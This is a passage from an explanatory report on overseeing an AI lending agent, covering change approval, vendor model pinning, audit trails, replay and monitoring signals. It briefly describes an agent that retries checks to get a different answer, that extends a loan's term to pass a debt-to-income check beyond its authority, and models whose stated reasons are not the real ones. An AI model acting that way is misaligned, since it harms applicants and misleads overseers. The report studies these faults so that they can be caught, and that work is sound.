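The bound also assumes that the trials resemble live cases. A shadow run in June will include few December bonuses, so a clean result would be weak evidence about the fault the lender has already had. The bound applies only to the average breach rate across all applicants. If 5% of applicants are self-employed, 299 random trials will include about 15 of them, and 15 clean trials support only a breach rate under about 18% for that group. If engineers use the test cases to improve the agent, the results become unreliable, because the agent may do better on those cases than on new ones.

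Running a few cases many times provides less evidence than the number of runs suggests. Suppose the lender runs 60 applications five times each and gets 300 clean results. If the agent treats each application the same way every time, these amount to only 60 independent trials and support a breach rate under 4.9%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates variation between runs of one task from variation between tasks. The evidence also depends on how many breaches the checkers notice. If they notice only half, 299 apparently clean trials support a rate under 2%, not 1%.

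### Which changes need a fresh approval

Re-approval is a new decision to let a materially changed system keep its authority. The lender should require it only for changes that could affect what the agent decides or how much harm it could do. These include giving new powers to an unchanged model. Mayer Brown recommends change control for any expansion of an agent's access, integrations or autonomy.

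| Change | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A different language model or model version | Re-approval | It can affect every step the agent takes |
| A new tool, wider data access or fewer human approvals | Re-approval | The agent can do more damage, even if it behaves as before |
| A new use, such as car loans | Re-approval | The old tests covered different cases |
| Instructions about what to request, propose or hand over | Re-approval | They can change who gets a loan |
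| A new order of steps | Re-approval if a check moves or the agent sees different information | The agent may act before a check has run |
| A lower debt-to-income ceiling | Routine, once the credit committee has approved it | Boundary tests and a replay of old applications show the effect |
| A new payslip layout | Routine if the document model reads a sample correctly | The fault, if there is one, is easy to isolate |
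| A new greeting, or more server capacity | Routine | It should not affect any decision |

Routine changes still need tests, and they need a second engineer to check the installation, a step Knight Capital lacked. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen regression suite, a fixed set of cases that covers core workflows and past failures. The suite would run automatically after any change to the model, prompts or document retrieval, and after major updates to the documents. The new answers needn't match the old ones word for word, but a weakened refusal or a new factual error would count against the release. The lender should keep the case of the applicant with the bonus in its suite permanently.

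Small changes can add up to a large one. If each of 12 routine updates alters 0.5% of decisions, none exceeds a 1% limit, but together they could alter up to 6%. The lender should therefore compare each new version with the last one it formally approved, as well as with the one it replaces.

The table works only if the lender knows that something has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes three triggers for disclosing or re-evaluating a change: new capabilities, a shift in behaviour and a changed component. The behavioural trigger is especially useful to a vendor's customers, because they can apply it without the vendor's cooperation. If the regression suite produces different decisions when nobody at the lender has changed anything, the lender has reason to suspend its approval and call the vendor.

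### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Before replacing a version, the lender should run the old and new versions on the same applications and compare them case by case. Suppose it does this with 1,000 old applications whose correct outcomes it has established:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
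| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Both versions are right 95% of the time, so the average alone would show no change. But the new version gets 30 cases wrong that the old one got right. At 10,000 applications a month, that would be 300 people. They might have something in common, such as part-time work, but the lender won't know until someone reads the 30 files.

Real updates can break tasks the old version handled correctly, even when average accuracy improves. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared the old and new versions in five updates to small open-weight models from four families. The updates raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 problems each, and each new version failed between 10 and 17 of the problems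 its old version had solved. Each model always chose its most likely next word, so random variation between runs doesn't explain these failures. The rates won't carry over to lending, because it is a different task from programming and a bank's vendor would probably use far larger models.

Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would go wrong, so that a firm could send risky cases back to the old model. No single signal worked across tasks and updates. In their trial, sending 10% of cases back helped only if the mistakes it repaired outnumbered the improvements it lost. Their method needs access to a model's internal calculations, which customers of hosted models don't usually have.

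An agent's results can vary between runs of the same test, which makes it harder to compare two versions. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports that one system for diagnosing faults scored 62%, 69% and 76% on three passes through the same cases with a weaker model. A firm that ran two versions once each could easily pick the worse one. With a stronger model, the share of cases solved on some passes but not others fell from about a third to 7–8%, so a firm that chooses a cheaper model may have to spend some of the savings on repeated tests.

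The lender can measure this noise by running the old version twice on the same cases and comparing the results. If about 25 cases flip each way between those runs, 30 flips each way under the new version are not surprising. To judge which version is better overall, the lender should look only at the flipped cases. If the versions were equally good, a flip would be as likely to go one way as the other. With 20 flips, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so 15 new mistakes against 5 improvements would be fairly strong evidence that the update is worse.

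### When the vendor changes the model

Suppliers can make such changes without the lender's agreement. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a warning from the law firm Polsinelli that a vendor can switch to models that its contract predates. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium also said that firms have limited visibility of suppliers' update schedules.

The usual technical defence is version pinning, which means calling a model by the name of a dated snapshot, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", instead of an alias, such as "gpt-4o", which leads to whichever version the provider currently chooses. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends calling the snapshot, recording its name with each run and moving to a new one only through change control. A model can change substantially while keeping the same name. For example, the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran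 without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, according to research cited in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026).

Pinning offers less protection than it seems to. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model providers and found that all offered versioned names, but only five documented a snapshot that customers could pin. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one in the published safety tests. Their study relied on public material, so it would not show any better terms that a large bank had negotiated. Even if a snapshot stays fixed, the provider may change the safety filters or hidden instructions around the model. The example lender buys its agent from a vendor that uses another company's model. Only the vendor can pin that model, so the lender must require pinning in its contract with the vendor.

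A pinned version also has a retirement date. *AI Assurance* (2026) puts the usual life of a hosted model at 12 to 18 months from general release. If the lender took four months to test and approve each version, it would use up between a fifth and a third of that life before full launch. It should record each version's retirement date in its inventory and start testing the replacement well before that date.

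The contract can give the lender time for this. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* advises banks to review their vendor terms for notice of changes, incident reporting, audit or access rights, responsibility for errors and exit options. The lender might ask for 90 days' notice of a new model, with both versions available throughout so that it can compare them. It should also secure an explicit right to test, because six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside evaluation. A lender of this size may not get everything it asks for. If the vendor refuses to give notice of changes, the lender can give the agent less authority, for example by letting it prepare applications but not book loans.

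An exit clause is of little use if the lender can't operate without the vendor. The lender should test this before it needs to leave, by running the regression suite on another supplier's model and having staff process a day's applications by hand. If each application took 30 minutes, a month's 10,000 applications would take 5,000 hours, or the work of about 31 full-time employees.

### Approving often or approving once

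Frequent re-approval is expensive. Suppose a full re-approval costs the lender $50,000 and a routine test $2,000. Fully re-approving all 20 changes a year would cost $1 million. Fully re-approving only five and routinely testing the other 15 would cost $280,000, which is $230,000 more than a single annual approval. But one undetected fault could cost more than the lender saved by approving the system only once a year. If a fault affected 1% of applications for six months, the lender would have mishandled 600 applications, and putting them right at $400 each would cost $240,000. The cost per case can be much higher, as Wells Fargo's compensation for wrongly refused mortgage help averaged about $24,000 an account.

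Besides costing money, frequent approval can delay corrections. If the lender finds the bonus fault but the correction waits six weeks for a committee, the agent will keep making bad loans. People who must approve hundreds of changes may also stop reading them. Banks already have limited capacity for this work. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, based on a survey of banks, reports that validation volumes rose by more than 10% in a year. Only 18% of the European banks surveyed had developed validation standards for generative AI, and 4% had built dedicated tools. The survey's percentages for generative AI all fit a sample of 28 banks, so the 4% may be a single bank.

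McKinsey describes banks moving their lower-tier models from periodic validation to validation when something triggers it. That makes sense for a model that drafts memos. For an agent that grants credit, the lender should combine triggers with a fixed annual review, because triggers miss changes that nobody noticed. To avoid some delay, engineers should be able to restrict the agent immediately, by removing one of its tools or sending more cases to a person, with a review within days in case the restriction blocks good applicants, but changes that give the agent more authority should wait for the tests.

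## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

Suppose the lender refuses an application in March, approves a new language model for its agent in May, and receives a complaint about the refusal in December. If staff run the application again, they will learn only how the new system treats it. To find out how the old system reached its decision, they need evidence that the lender saved in March. An audit trail is meant to provide this evidence by retaining a record of the inputs, versions, steps, approvals and actions behind a decision.

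### One refusal, field by field

Take the applicant who asked for $12,000 over three years, and assume the lender has corrected the way it reads payslips. It now leaves out her one-off bonus and finds an income of $4,600. Her debt-to-income ratio is 41.3%, so the rules service refuses her. The lender's trail should contain the following:

| Field | Entry for this application | What goes wrong without it |
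|---|---|---|
| Common identifier | One case number, attached to every event | Staff cannot tell which tool calls belong to her application |
| Order and time | A sequence number for each event, and a time from one central clock | A missing event leaves no visible gap |
| Identity | The agent's own account, and the vendor that runs the agent | The agent's actions look like those of any program that shares the account |
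| Delegated authority | The purpose statement in force, who approved it, and the tools it allowed that day | Nobody can tell whether the agent had permission to act |
| Input snapshot | Her documents as uploaded, and the figures taken from them: $4,600 counted as income, $400 of bonus left out | Nobody can check the $4,600 |
| Versions | The language model's dated name, the agent's instructions, the document and default models, rule DTI-01 version 3, and each tool | Staff may explain her refusal by a rule or model that came later |
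| Tool responses | Her credit file as received, showing debt payments of $1,500 a month, and her estimated default risk of 3.1% | The credit bureau may since have changed her file |
| Proposed action | Refuse; the agent's note cites her short time in her job | Staff cannot compare the agent's proposal with the decision |
| Check results | Debt-to-income 41.3% against a limit of 40%: fail. Default risk 3.1% against 4%: pass | The lender cannot prove its reason |
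| Approval | None required for a refusal under a coded rule | A blank could mean that someone skipped a review |
| Executed action | The refusal letter as sent, with its date | The lender can show that it decided, but not what it told her |

The input snapshot should also contain the exact text the language model received, including its instructions and any policy passages it looked up. If the lender keeps only the agent's summary, and that summary omits the bonus, nobody can later check whether the lender was right to leave it out.

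The common identifier is easy to overlook. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a live system that checks the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The tools' logs were good enough for fixing faults, but an auditor could not use a case number to find the tool calls behind that case. The team then added the case number to every tool call, which meant changing and retesting every tool. Requiring the number before anyone builds the tools is much less work.

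Guda and colleagues also set out conditions under which a program can confirm, from the case number alone, that a decision can be reconstructed:

- Every event carries the case number, and the sequence numbers have no gaps.
- Every tool call was within the agent's permissions.
- The policy that the agent used had been approved and was in force at the time.
- Every input to the language model has evidence that the system removed personal details first.
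- The record contains the decision, the factors behind it and at least one tool call, and the events link together.

If any condition fails, the case goes to a person before the decision takes effect. The lender could use the same design to hold back a refusal letter until its audit trail is complete.

Guda and colleagues prove that their check passes exactly when the conditions hold, but they assume that every tool call and model call goes through the logging path. A script that calls the credit bureau directly would leave no event and no gap in the numbering. The lender can look for such calls by comparing its log with an outside count, such as the bureau's bill. If the bureau bills for 10,040 lookups and the log contains 10,000, 40 lookups went unrecorded. Guda and colleagues acknowledge that a complete record can still describe a wrong decision.

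### Tracing, hash chains and write-once storage

Many engineers already use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing a request as it moves between programs, to record what their software does. It represents each step as a "span", with a start time, an end time, a link to the step that caused it and details such as the name of the model. All the spans in one request share a trace ID, so an engineer can quickly see that a credit lookup failed or took nine seconds.

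*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) points out that tracing systems of this kind observe software for debugging and don't establish whether an action was authorised. Firms also often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A 1% sample would cover 100 of the lender's 10,000 monthly applications, so an applicant who complains would probably not be among them. Engineers often leave out prompts and model outputs to protect privacy. One application may also produce several traces, for example if the applicant takes two days to find a payslip, so each trace needs the case number. OpenTelemetry is a sensible format for the trail, but the lender must still decide what to record in it.

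An ordinary log is also easy to alter. A hash chain makes alterations visible. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data, and changing one character of the data produces a completely different code. In a hash chain, each event's hash covers both the event and the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = hash(event *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If someone changes the applicant's income from $4,600 to $4,400 in the fourth event, the fourth hash no longer matches the one that went into the fifth, so a simple program can find the change. But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every later hash in seconds. Deleting the last few events also leaves a shorter chain that looks valid. The lender can guard against both by sending the latest hash each day to someone outside the team, such as internal audit, because a rewritten or shortened log would no longer match the copy.

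Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a record until a set date. US brokers must keep many electronic records either in this kind of storage or in a system that preserves every change. Digital signatures add evidence of who made the record, as long as nobody has stolen the signing key.

None of these methods shows that a record was true when the system wrote it. If the document model had read her income as $5,000, the hash chain and the write-once disk would have preserved the wrong figure.

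### The "Proof of Execution" proposal

Rhodes and Kang, who work for the software company AlphaBitCore, propose combining permission, action and record in one object that a program can check. An execution has three parts: a contract that states what the agent may do and when that permission ends, a signed and hash-linked stream of events, and a replay context that lists the versions and inputs used.

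The agent can only propose actions. A gateway allows or denies each one, and a separate component, the effector, is the only one with the credentials to change anything. Before it makes a change, the effector must record it and receive a signed acknowledgement. The lender's booking tool could play this role. A validator then checks five things:

1. The run began with permission under a contract that was valid at the time.
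2. Each action that changed something had the gateway's permission, and that permission covered it.
3. No denied action led to a change.
4. The events are signed, in order and correctly linked.
5. The recorded versions and inputs match their hashes.

If all five hold and the record is well formed, the system can issue a certificate, which the firm can require before the next step.

In a prototype on one machine, the checks added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, which is trivial for a loan but might matter in fast trading. Rhodes and Kang also attacked their own system by bypassing the gateway and by altering records, 10,000 times each, and the validator rejected every attempt. The altered records broke the hash links, which are meant to reveal such changes. Rhodes and Kang rightly say that these results confirm only that the mechanism works as designed and don't show that the system is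 secure.

The main risk comes from the design's assumptions. Someone who steals the credentials for the loan ledger can book a loan that leaves no event. If a contract permits loans at 45% debt-to-income, those loans get certificates. Rhodes and Kang's replay guarantee also assumes that the software always gives the same result for the same inputs, which hosted language models don't always do. A firm could get around this by saving the model's output and treating it as a fixed input, but then the replay would test every component except the model.

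The proposal's engineering rules are useful even without the certificates. The most valuable is that the component that plans an action should not hold the credentials to carry it out.

### What happened, why, and whether it would happen again

A complete trail shows what happened, in this case that the rules service compared 41.3% with 40% and the lender sent a refusal. An explanation identifies the facts that caused the refusal. Replay means rerunning the decision from the saved inputs and versions to see whether the result is the same.

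*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) points out that a firm may be able to explain a decision but not replay it, or the reverse. A bank might know why it refused a mortgage but no longer have the system that refused it. Or it might be able to reproduce a money-laundering check exactly without knowing why the system escalated the case.

The agent's note on the refused applicant cites her short time in her job. That is a plausible reason to refuse a loan, but the rules service never used it. A language model generates its reasons the same way it generates any other text, with no guarantee that they match what led to its proposal. Turpin and colleagues showed this in a 2023 study, which Han cites, by arranging sample questions so that the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but justified it on other grounds. Today's models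 may do this less often, but a lender still shouldn't treat a model's account of itself as evidence without testing it.

The lender can test the reason for a refusal by changing a single fact and running the decision again. If the applicant's existing debt payments were $60 a month lower, her ratio would be ($1,440 + $400) / $4,600, or exactly 40%, and she would pass. If she had been in her job for ten years, the rules service would still refuse her. The reason is therefore her debts relative to her income, not her time in the job. The test is simple because the lender owns the rules service and can run it as often as it likes.

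### What the lender must tell the applicant

In the US, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, requires that the reasons a lender gives "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender copied the agent's note into its letter, it would break this rule even though it was right to refuse her. If the agent's notes gave a wrong reason in 5% of cases and the lender copied them all, it could send up to 300 inaccurate letters a month.

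Under the commentary, when a lender combines a scoring model with a judgmental assessment, the reasons must also come from the part that the applicant failed. This applicant passed the default model, so the lender shouldn't list factors from that model. If a single negative factor triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that factor but doesn't have to explain how or why it counted against her. A lender that uses the regulation's sample forms can't just tick the closest reason on the list, according to the text of the regulation on CustomsMobile.

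In 2023 the CFPB published a circular that applied these requirements to AI and other complex credit models, and in May 2025 it withdrew the circular. Guda and colleagues note that lenders must still give accurate reasons, because that requirement comes from Regulation B itself and the 2026 amendments did not change it.

The commentary is written for decisions made by either a scoring system or a person. An agent that reads a whole file and refuses on its own judgment fits neither category well. The lender would have to show which factors the agent considered, and the agent's own account would be weak evidence of that. This is another reason to block refusals that rest only on the agent's judgment. When a person decides, the reasons given must relate to what that person actually reviewed, so the audit trail needs to record whether the reviewer opened the payslips or read only the agent's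 summary.

### Han's verifiability gap

Han, a data scientist at Baylor University, asks how far firms can rely on being able to reproduce their decisions. He defines the verifiability gap as the shortfall between the evidence that a decision requires and the evidence the firm can supply:

gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)

An agent with more authority needs more verification, so a firm needs more evidence for an agent that refuses loans than for one that summarises files. How far the firm's evidence falls short also depends on who is asking, what standard of proof they apply and how much time has passed. The firm can close this gap by giving the agent less authority, keeping better records or preserving the system as it was when it made the decision.

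Han also expresses the gap in bits of information, but his studies test how reproduction can fail and don't calculate the gap for any actual decision. For now the measure is a way of thinking about the problem, and a bank couldn't put it in a monthly report.

**New releases of a hosted model.** Han gave the same 32 invented cases to four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, issued over 185 days. The cases covered credit, trading, money laundering and portfolio changes, and each release handled every case three times. Han then compared each later release's most common action in each case with the first release's. The second release chose the same action in all 32 cases, but agreement then fell to 29 of 32 (0.906). Every change was towards caution, such as "hold" instead of "buy". Different cases changed in the third and fourth releases, so a bank that knew only the totals wouldn't know which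 old decisions to re-examine.

Only three of the 32 cases showed a change. The cases aren't a random sample of real decisions, and even if they were, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 25%.

Han also couldn't set Claude Opus 5's temperature to zero, because the provider had withdrawn the setting. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, a model normally picks the most likely word each time, which makes replay easier but doesn't guarantee it. A smaller hosted model with its temperature at zero and its version fixed still gave a different action in one of 320 runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in one of 960 runs, turning a clear loan approval into a referral. Han treats these as counterexamples showing that a firm can't count on exact replay from a hosted model. One deviation per model is too few to estimate how often replay fails.

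In the second study, Han ran a small language model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, on his own machine with the temperature at zero. He compared a single agent with a chain of ten. Each design made the same decisions on every run, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. A bank that reorganised its agents could therefore change its decisions without changing its model or its written policy.

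Han then let the temperature vary and tried chains of up to 50 agents. The average share of runs that gave a case's most common action fell from 0.912 with one agent to 0.750 with five, then rose to 0.875 with forty. With forty agents, the system escalated all eight money-laundering cases. It had begun to treat different cases alike, so the rise was not an improvement.

Han's design made this more likely, because only the first three agents saw the case itself and the rest worked from other agents' reports. A bank that let its final agent read the original file might not have the same problem. Han also notes that longer chains had more agents working side by side and more text to process, so he can't attribute the effect to length alone.

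The third study is the most convincing, and it doesn't involve a language model. Han trained two versions of a simple statistical model on real home-equity credit data, using a third more records for the second version, and tested both on 1,937 applications that neither had seen. The two versions ranked applicants by risk almost equally well (0.7901 and 0.7899, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they reached different decisions on 23 applications, or 1.2%.

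In one of them, the estimated risk fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, below the 0.55 cut-off for refusal, so a refusal became a referral to a person. A bank that had kept only the new version could not have reproduced the refusal, and any explanation from that version would have described a different decision. When Han ran the old version, it refused the application again. He then changed three of the applicant's facts, one at a time, and each change turned the refusal into a referral, as expected from the stated reasons.

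If a refresh of the example lender's default model changed the same share of decisions, it would affect about 119 applications a month. The remedy is to keep the old model, which takes almost no storage. Han's old model used five facts about each applicant, so the bank could store it as fewer than 20 numbers.

**A model can be consistent and still judge badly.** For the fourth study, Han gave 32 of those real applications to small language models. With one agent and the temperature at zero, the three-billion-parameter model gave the same decision and an identical record every time. It also approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom the old statistical model had refused. The statistical model may have been wrong about some of them, but a system that approves everyone is no use to a lender. In chains of 50 agents, the three-billion-parameter model refused 30 of the 32, and an eight-billion-parameter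 model referred 30 to a person.

The lender's boundary cases for the 40% rule would expose such a system at once.

Han's paper is a single-author preprint, and most of its tests use 32 cases and models much smaller than a bank would probably buy. Its results show that these failures can happen, but not how common they are in banks. Han measured whether decisions could be reproduced, but not whether the models' explanations were true.

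### How long to keep it, and what to leave out

Regulation B's 25-month retention period usually starts the day the lender sends its decision, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*. A chart by Consumer Compliance Outlook shows that the rule also covers refusal notices and written complaints that allege a violation. But 25 months is often too short. An applicant has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a lender that deletes everything after 25 months could have no evidence to answer a claim. A three-year loan can also default in its thirtieth month, when the lender may want to check whether it read the borrower's income correctly.

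The commentary makes an exception for a lender that decides mechanically, using only the items entered into its system. Such a lender may keep those items and discard the rest of the application. The CFPB amended Regulation B in July 2026, so a lender should check the current wording before relying on this exception. It would be a poor fit for the example lender, whose system takes in whole documents and whose agent writes about them. If the lender discarded the payslip, it could still show that it had used an income of $5,000, but it couldn't show that the figure was wrong.

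EU data protection law requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Bank statements can reveal an applicant's illnesses or donations to her church, and a thief who breaks into the audit trail gets all of this information. But deleting the documents early would remove the evidence needed to reconstruct the decision, so the lender has to limit access and separate what it needs from what it doesn't.

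A firm can reduce the data sent to the language model. In the system that Guda and colleagues describe, software extracts the necessary fields and replaces personal details with tokens before anything reaches the model. The list that links tokens to people never leaves the firm's controlled environment. The lender would have to keep that list for as long as it keeps the audit trail, or it couldn't tell whose application the model had processed. The model also has less context, so unusual cases have to go to a person.

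Deletion can also conflict with a hash chain, because removing one applicant's data would break the links. The lender can avoid this by encrypting each applicant's documents with a separate key and putting only the hashes of the encrypted files in the chain. Destroying the key when the retention period ends makes the documents unreadable but leaves the chain intact. The lender shouldn't put a plain hash of an applicant's income in the chain, because anyone could hash every whole-dollar income up to $20,000 and find the match in under a second.

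A reasonable schedule for the lender might be:

| Record | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, tool responses and the text the agent received and wrote | 25 months after the decision, or until an approved loan is repaid if later | The law requires the application records, and the lender may need to check a default |
| The figures used, the rule, the reason and the letter | A little over five years | The applicant may sue |
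| Old versions of the rules service and default model | As long as the lender keeps any decision they made | They contain no customer documents and allow replay |
| Engineers' duplicate traces | 30 days | They help only with recent faults |

Storage costs are a weak reason to keep less data. Rhodes and Kang's record of a standard run with eight events is about 1.1 kilobytes after compression, or 11 megabytes a month for the lender. This excludes the documents and the text the model read. If those add 2.5 megabytes per application, 25 months of applications would need about 625 gigabytes, which would cost around $20 a month at three cents a gigabyte. The larger costs are building tools that record the right things, protecting the data and paying people who can find what an auditor asks for.

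### Should firms have to be able to replay decisions?

Han wants firms to preserve everything needed to rerun an old decision, including the model itself where possible. If a provider won't allow this, he recommends that the firm run a model on its own machines or give the agent less authority. Replay has advantages over a written record. It can reveal missing information, because a decision that depended on an unrecorded fact may come out differently. Staff can also test a stated reason by changing one fact and rerunning the decision. A lender that finds a fault in its 40% rule can rerun every old refusal to identify the people affected.

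A strict replay requirement would be hard to justify for the whole system, however. Nobody can replay a human loan officer's decision, and the law has long accepted a file that shows what she reviewed and why she refused. Although a firm can question her, her memory may be unreliable, which is why lenders keep files. Replay can also give false comfort, since Han's small model repeated its decisions perfectly while approving everyone.

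The lender should be able to replay its rules service and default model exactly, because it owns both and they give the same result each time. For the agent, a complete record should be enough as long as every refusal comes from a coded rule, the default model or a person. Staff can then feed the agent's saved output into the other components and check that the rest of the decision follows. If the agent could refuse applicants on its own judgment, a record would not be enough, because nobody could test whether the agent's stated reasons were the real ones.

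The lender can test its records by giving ten old case numbers to someone who has never worked on the system and asking her to explain how each decision was made. If she can't work out why an applicant was refused, the lender should reduce the agent's authority until the records are fixed.

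## Monitoring the agent's behaviour before outcomes are known

A loan made today may not default until next year, so repayments won't reveal a fault that began this week. Staff can use the audit trail to see within minutes which tools the agent called and which actions the rules service blocked, and within a few days which applications it never finished.

Checking only the agent's final proposals would miss most of this. In its June draft, the FSB suggests judging an agent by whether its actions were appropriate as well as whether it achieved its goal. The FSB calls the assessment of agents "a live area of research", so the lender will have to develop many of its own measures.

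### Nine signals and when to act on them

The lender could start with the signals below. The levels are invented, and a real lender would take its own from the limited launch.

| Signal | Failure it can reveal | Normal level | Alert | Owner | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable documents | A new payslip layout | 2% of documents | Over 4% in a day | Data science | Read a sample by hand |
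| Tool calls | Loops or skipped steps | 8 per application | Daily average under 7 or over 9 | Engineering | Compare the steps with a normal case |
| Blocked actions | An agent attempting forbidden steps, or a check that no longer works | 10 a day | Over 20, or none | Lending operations | Read the blocked requests and test the check |
| Retries | A broken tool, or an agent seeking a different answer | 2% of calls | Over 5% in a day | Engineering | Suspend the tool or the application |
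| Abandoned applications | Cases the agent cannot handle | 3% idle for two days | Over 6% | Lending operations | Have staff finish them |
| Unsupported statements | Invented or misread facts in summaries | 1% of summaries | Over 3% in a day | Credit risk | Have reviewers work from the original documents |
| Referrals to a person | A missed trigger, or an overcautious agent | 12%, or 40 a day | Under 25 or over 55 in a day | Lending operations | Check whether the mix of applicants has changed |
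| Cost | Loops, or an unannounced change by the vendor | $0.40 per application | Daily average over $0.60 | Technology | Check versions and call the vendor |
| Actions outside the approved purpose | An agent exceeding its authority | None | Any | Head of lending operations | Remove the tool involved |

Abandoned applications are easy to overlook because they end without a decision and so don't appear in approval or refusal rates. The lender may still owe those applicants a reply within 30 days.

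The FSB prefers firms to set thresholds before they see the results, though it accepts that this is harder for agents. The lender can calculate thresholds for a simple count. About 333 applications arrive each day, and usually 12% of them, or about 40, go to a person. If every application had the same chance of referral, the standard deviation of the daily count would be √(333 × 0.12 × 0.88), or about 6. The limits of 25 and 55 are 2.5 standard deviations from the average, so the count would breach them by chance about once in 80 days.

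On the Tuesday described earlier, when referrals fell to 7%, the count would have been 23, low enough to trigger the alert. With limits of three standard deviations, the lower limit would have been 22 and there would have been no alert. But the tighter limits would also cause more false alarms, about one every nine days by chance if the lender applied them to nine independent signals. Real counts also vary more than this formula assumes, because a Sunday's applicants may differ from a Tuesday's, so the lender should compare Tuesdays with earlier Tuesdays.

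### Wrong actions with acceptable results

The applicant whose income is $4,600 asked for a three-year loan, which fails the debt-to-income check at 41.3%. The agent could then check a four-year loan with the rules service. Her monthly payment would fall from about $400 to $317, her ratio would fall to 39.5%, and the service would issue a pass. The booked loan would match its pass and comply with the lending policy, so every check described so far would succeed. But the longer loan would cost her about $840 more in interest, and the agent's purpose statement doesn't authorise it to change what she asked for.

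The lender can detect this by looking for a second request to the rules service with different terms and no message from the applicant in between. A program can run that search over every application.

The FSB suggests paying particular attention to patterns of tool access, such as an agent querying databases its task doesn't require or opening more customer records than it needs. The lender's agent should read exactly one person's records per application. If it reads the applicant's records and her husband's, the lender should investigate even if her loan is sound.

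The lender's inventory already lists the tools the agent may use, so a monitoring program can compare each day's tool calls with that list. According to the FSB, some of the more mature banks also certify reusable agents for use within defined boundaries, which they record in their inventories.

### Has the agent changed, or have the applicants?

Suppose referrals rise from 12% to 15% and stay there. Under input drift, the applications have changed and the agent treats each kind as it did before. Under behaviour drift, the agent has begun to treat the same kind of application differently. The overall rate can't distinguish them, but rates for separate groups often can:

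| | Salaried applicants | Self-employed applicants | Overall referral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 90% of applications, 10% referred | 10% of applications, 30% referred | 12% |
| Input drift | 75% of applications, 10% referred | 25% of applications, 30% referred | 15% |
| Behaviour drift | 90% of applications, 12.5% referred | 10% of applications, 37.5% referred | 15% |

If the lender finds input drift, it may need more reviewers, and it should check whether its tests included enough self-employed people. If it finds behaviour drift, it should look for a changed model, instruction or tool.

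Group rates can mislead if the applicants have changed in a way the lender doesn't measure. Running the regression suite every night is a cleaner test, because any shift in the results beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the system. The lender can also read its vendors' release notes to find new AI features it hasn't approved, as some banks in the FSB's case studies do.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of drift test. The FSB's draft describes a large bank that found the data used to train a trading model didn't represent the data it would meet in production, and postponed the model partly for this reason. If the bank had used the training data as its baseline, it might have seen "drift" on the first day.

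Aldridge and Krawciw propose monitoring behaviour drift by measuring how strongly a system's decisions respond to costs. They use the covariance of decisions and costs, which measures how far the two move together, and the firm compares the current figure with the one at validation. The covariance is an upper bound on what they call regret, and is exactly twice the regret when decisions respond linearly to costs. A firm can calculate it from observed costs and decisions without seeing inside the model, which would suit a lender that rents its agent. If the firm can also rerun the decision step, it can calculate the regret exactly.

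Aldridge and Krawciw have demonstrated the monitor only on synthetic data. It seems better suited to trading than to lending, because a trader often learns the cost of a decision within days, while a lender may wait a year to learn the cost of a bad loan. They also propose stopping a system when signals inside the model show low confidence, instead of trusting the confidence the model reports. The example lender can't do this unless its vendor exposes those signals.

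### Choosing a method of checking

Fixed checks in code are the best choice for any fault a program can recognise, such as a forbidden tool call or a figure in the agent's summary that appears in none of the applicant's documents. They are inexpensive to run on every case, but they find only faults that somebody anticipated. Many can run as runtime checks, before the agent acts.

Statistical alarms work without a definition of a wrong decision, and they can show that something has changed across many cases. But they don't show which decisions were bad, and they miss errors that are rare. If the agent mishandled 50 of the lender's 10,000 monthly applications, the referral rate might not change noticeably.

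A second language model can check each case for behaviour that code can't detect, such as pressing an applicant to accept a longer loan. The FSB expects some firms to need AI for this work, because an agent may take hundreds of steps and people can't watch them all in real time. The firm and its staff remain accountable for anything the second model misses.

People can read only a small sample, but they may notice a problem that nobody thought to code or describe to the reviewer. A random sample also independently checks the other methods. The lender should use all four methods, with code checking the known rules and people dividing their time between the reviewer's flags and random cases.

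### What a reviewer's flags mean

Suppose a reviewer model reads all 10,000 of a month's decisions, of which 0.5% violate policy. It detects 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the compliant decisions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No violation | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 244 flags, or 18%, are correct. Most are false alarms because compliant decisions outnumber violations by about 200 to 1, not because the reviewer is especially bad. If each flagged file takes 15 minutes to check, staff will spend 61 hours a month on flags, including about 50 hours on false alarms.

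The flagged rate of 2.44% is also nearly five times the true violation rate, so the lender shouldn't report it to its board as a violation rate. If *p* is the true rate, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, then:

flagged rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *a*

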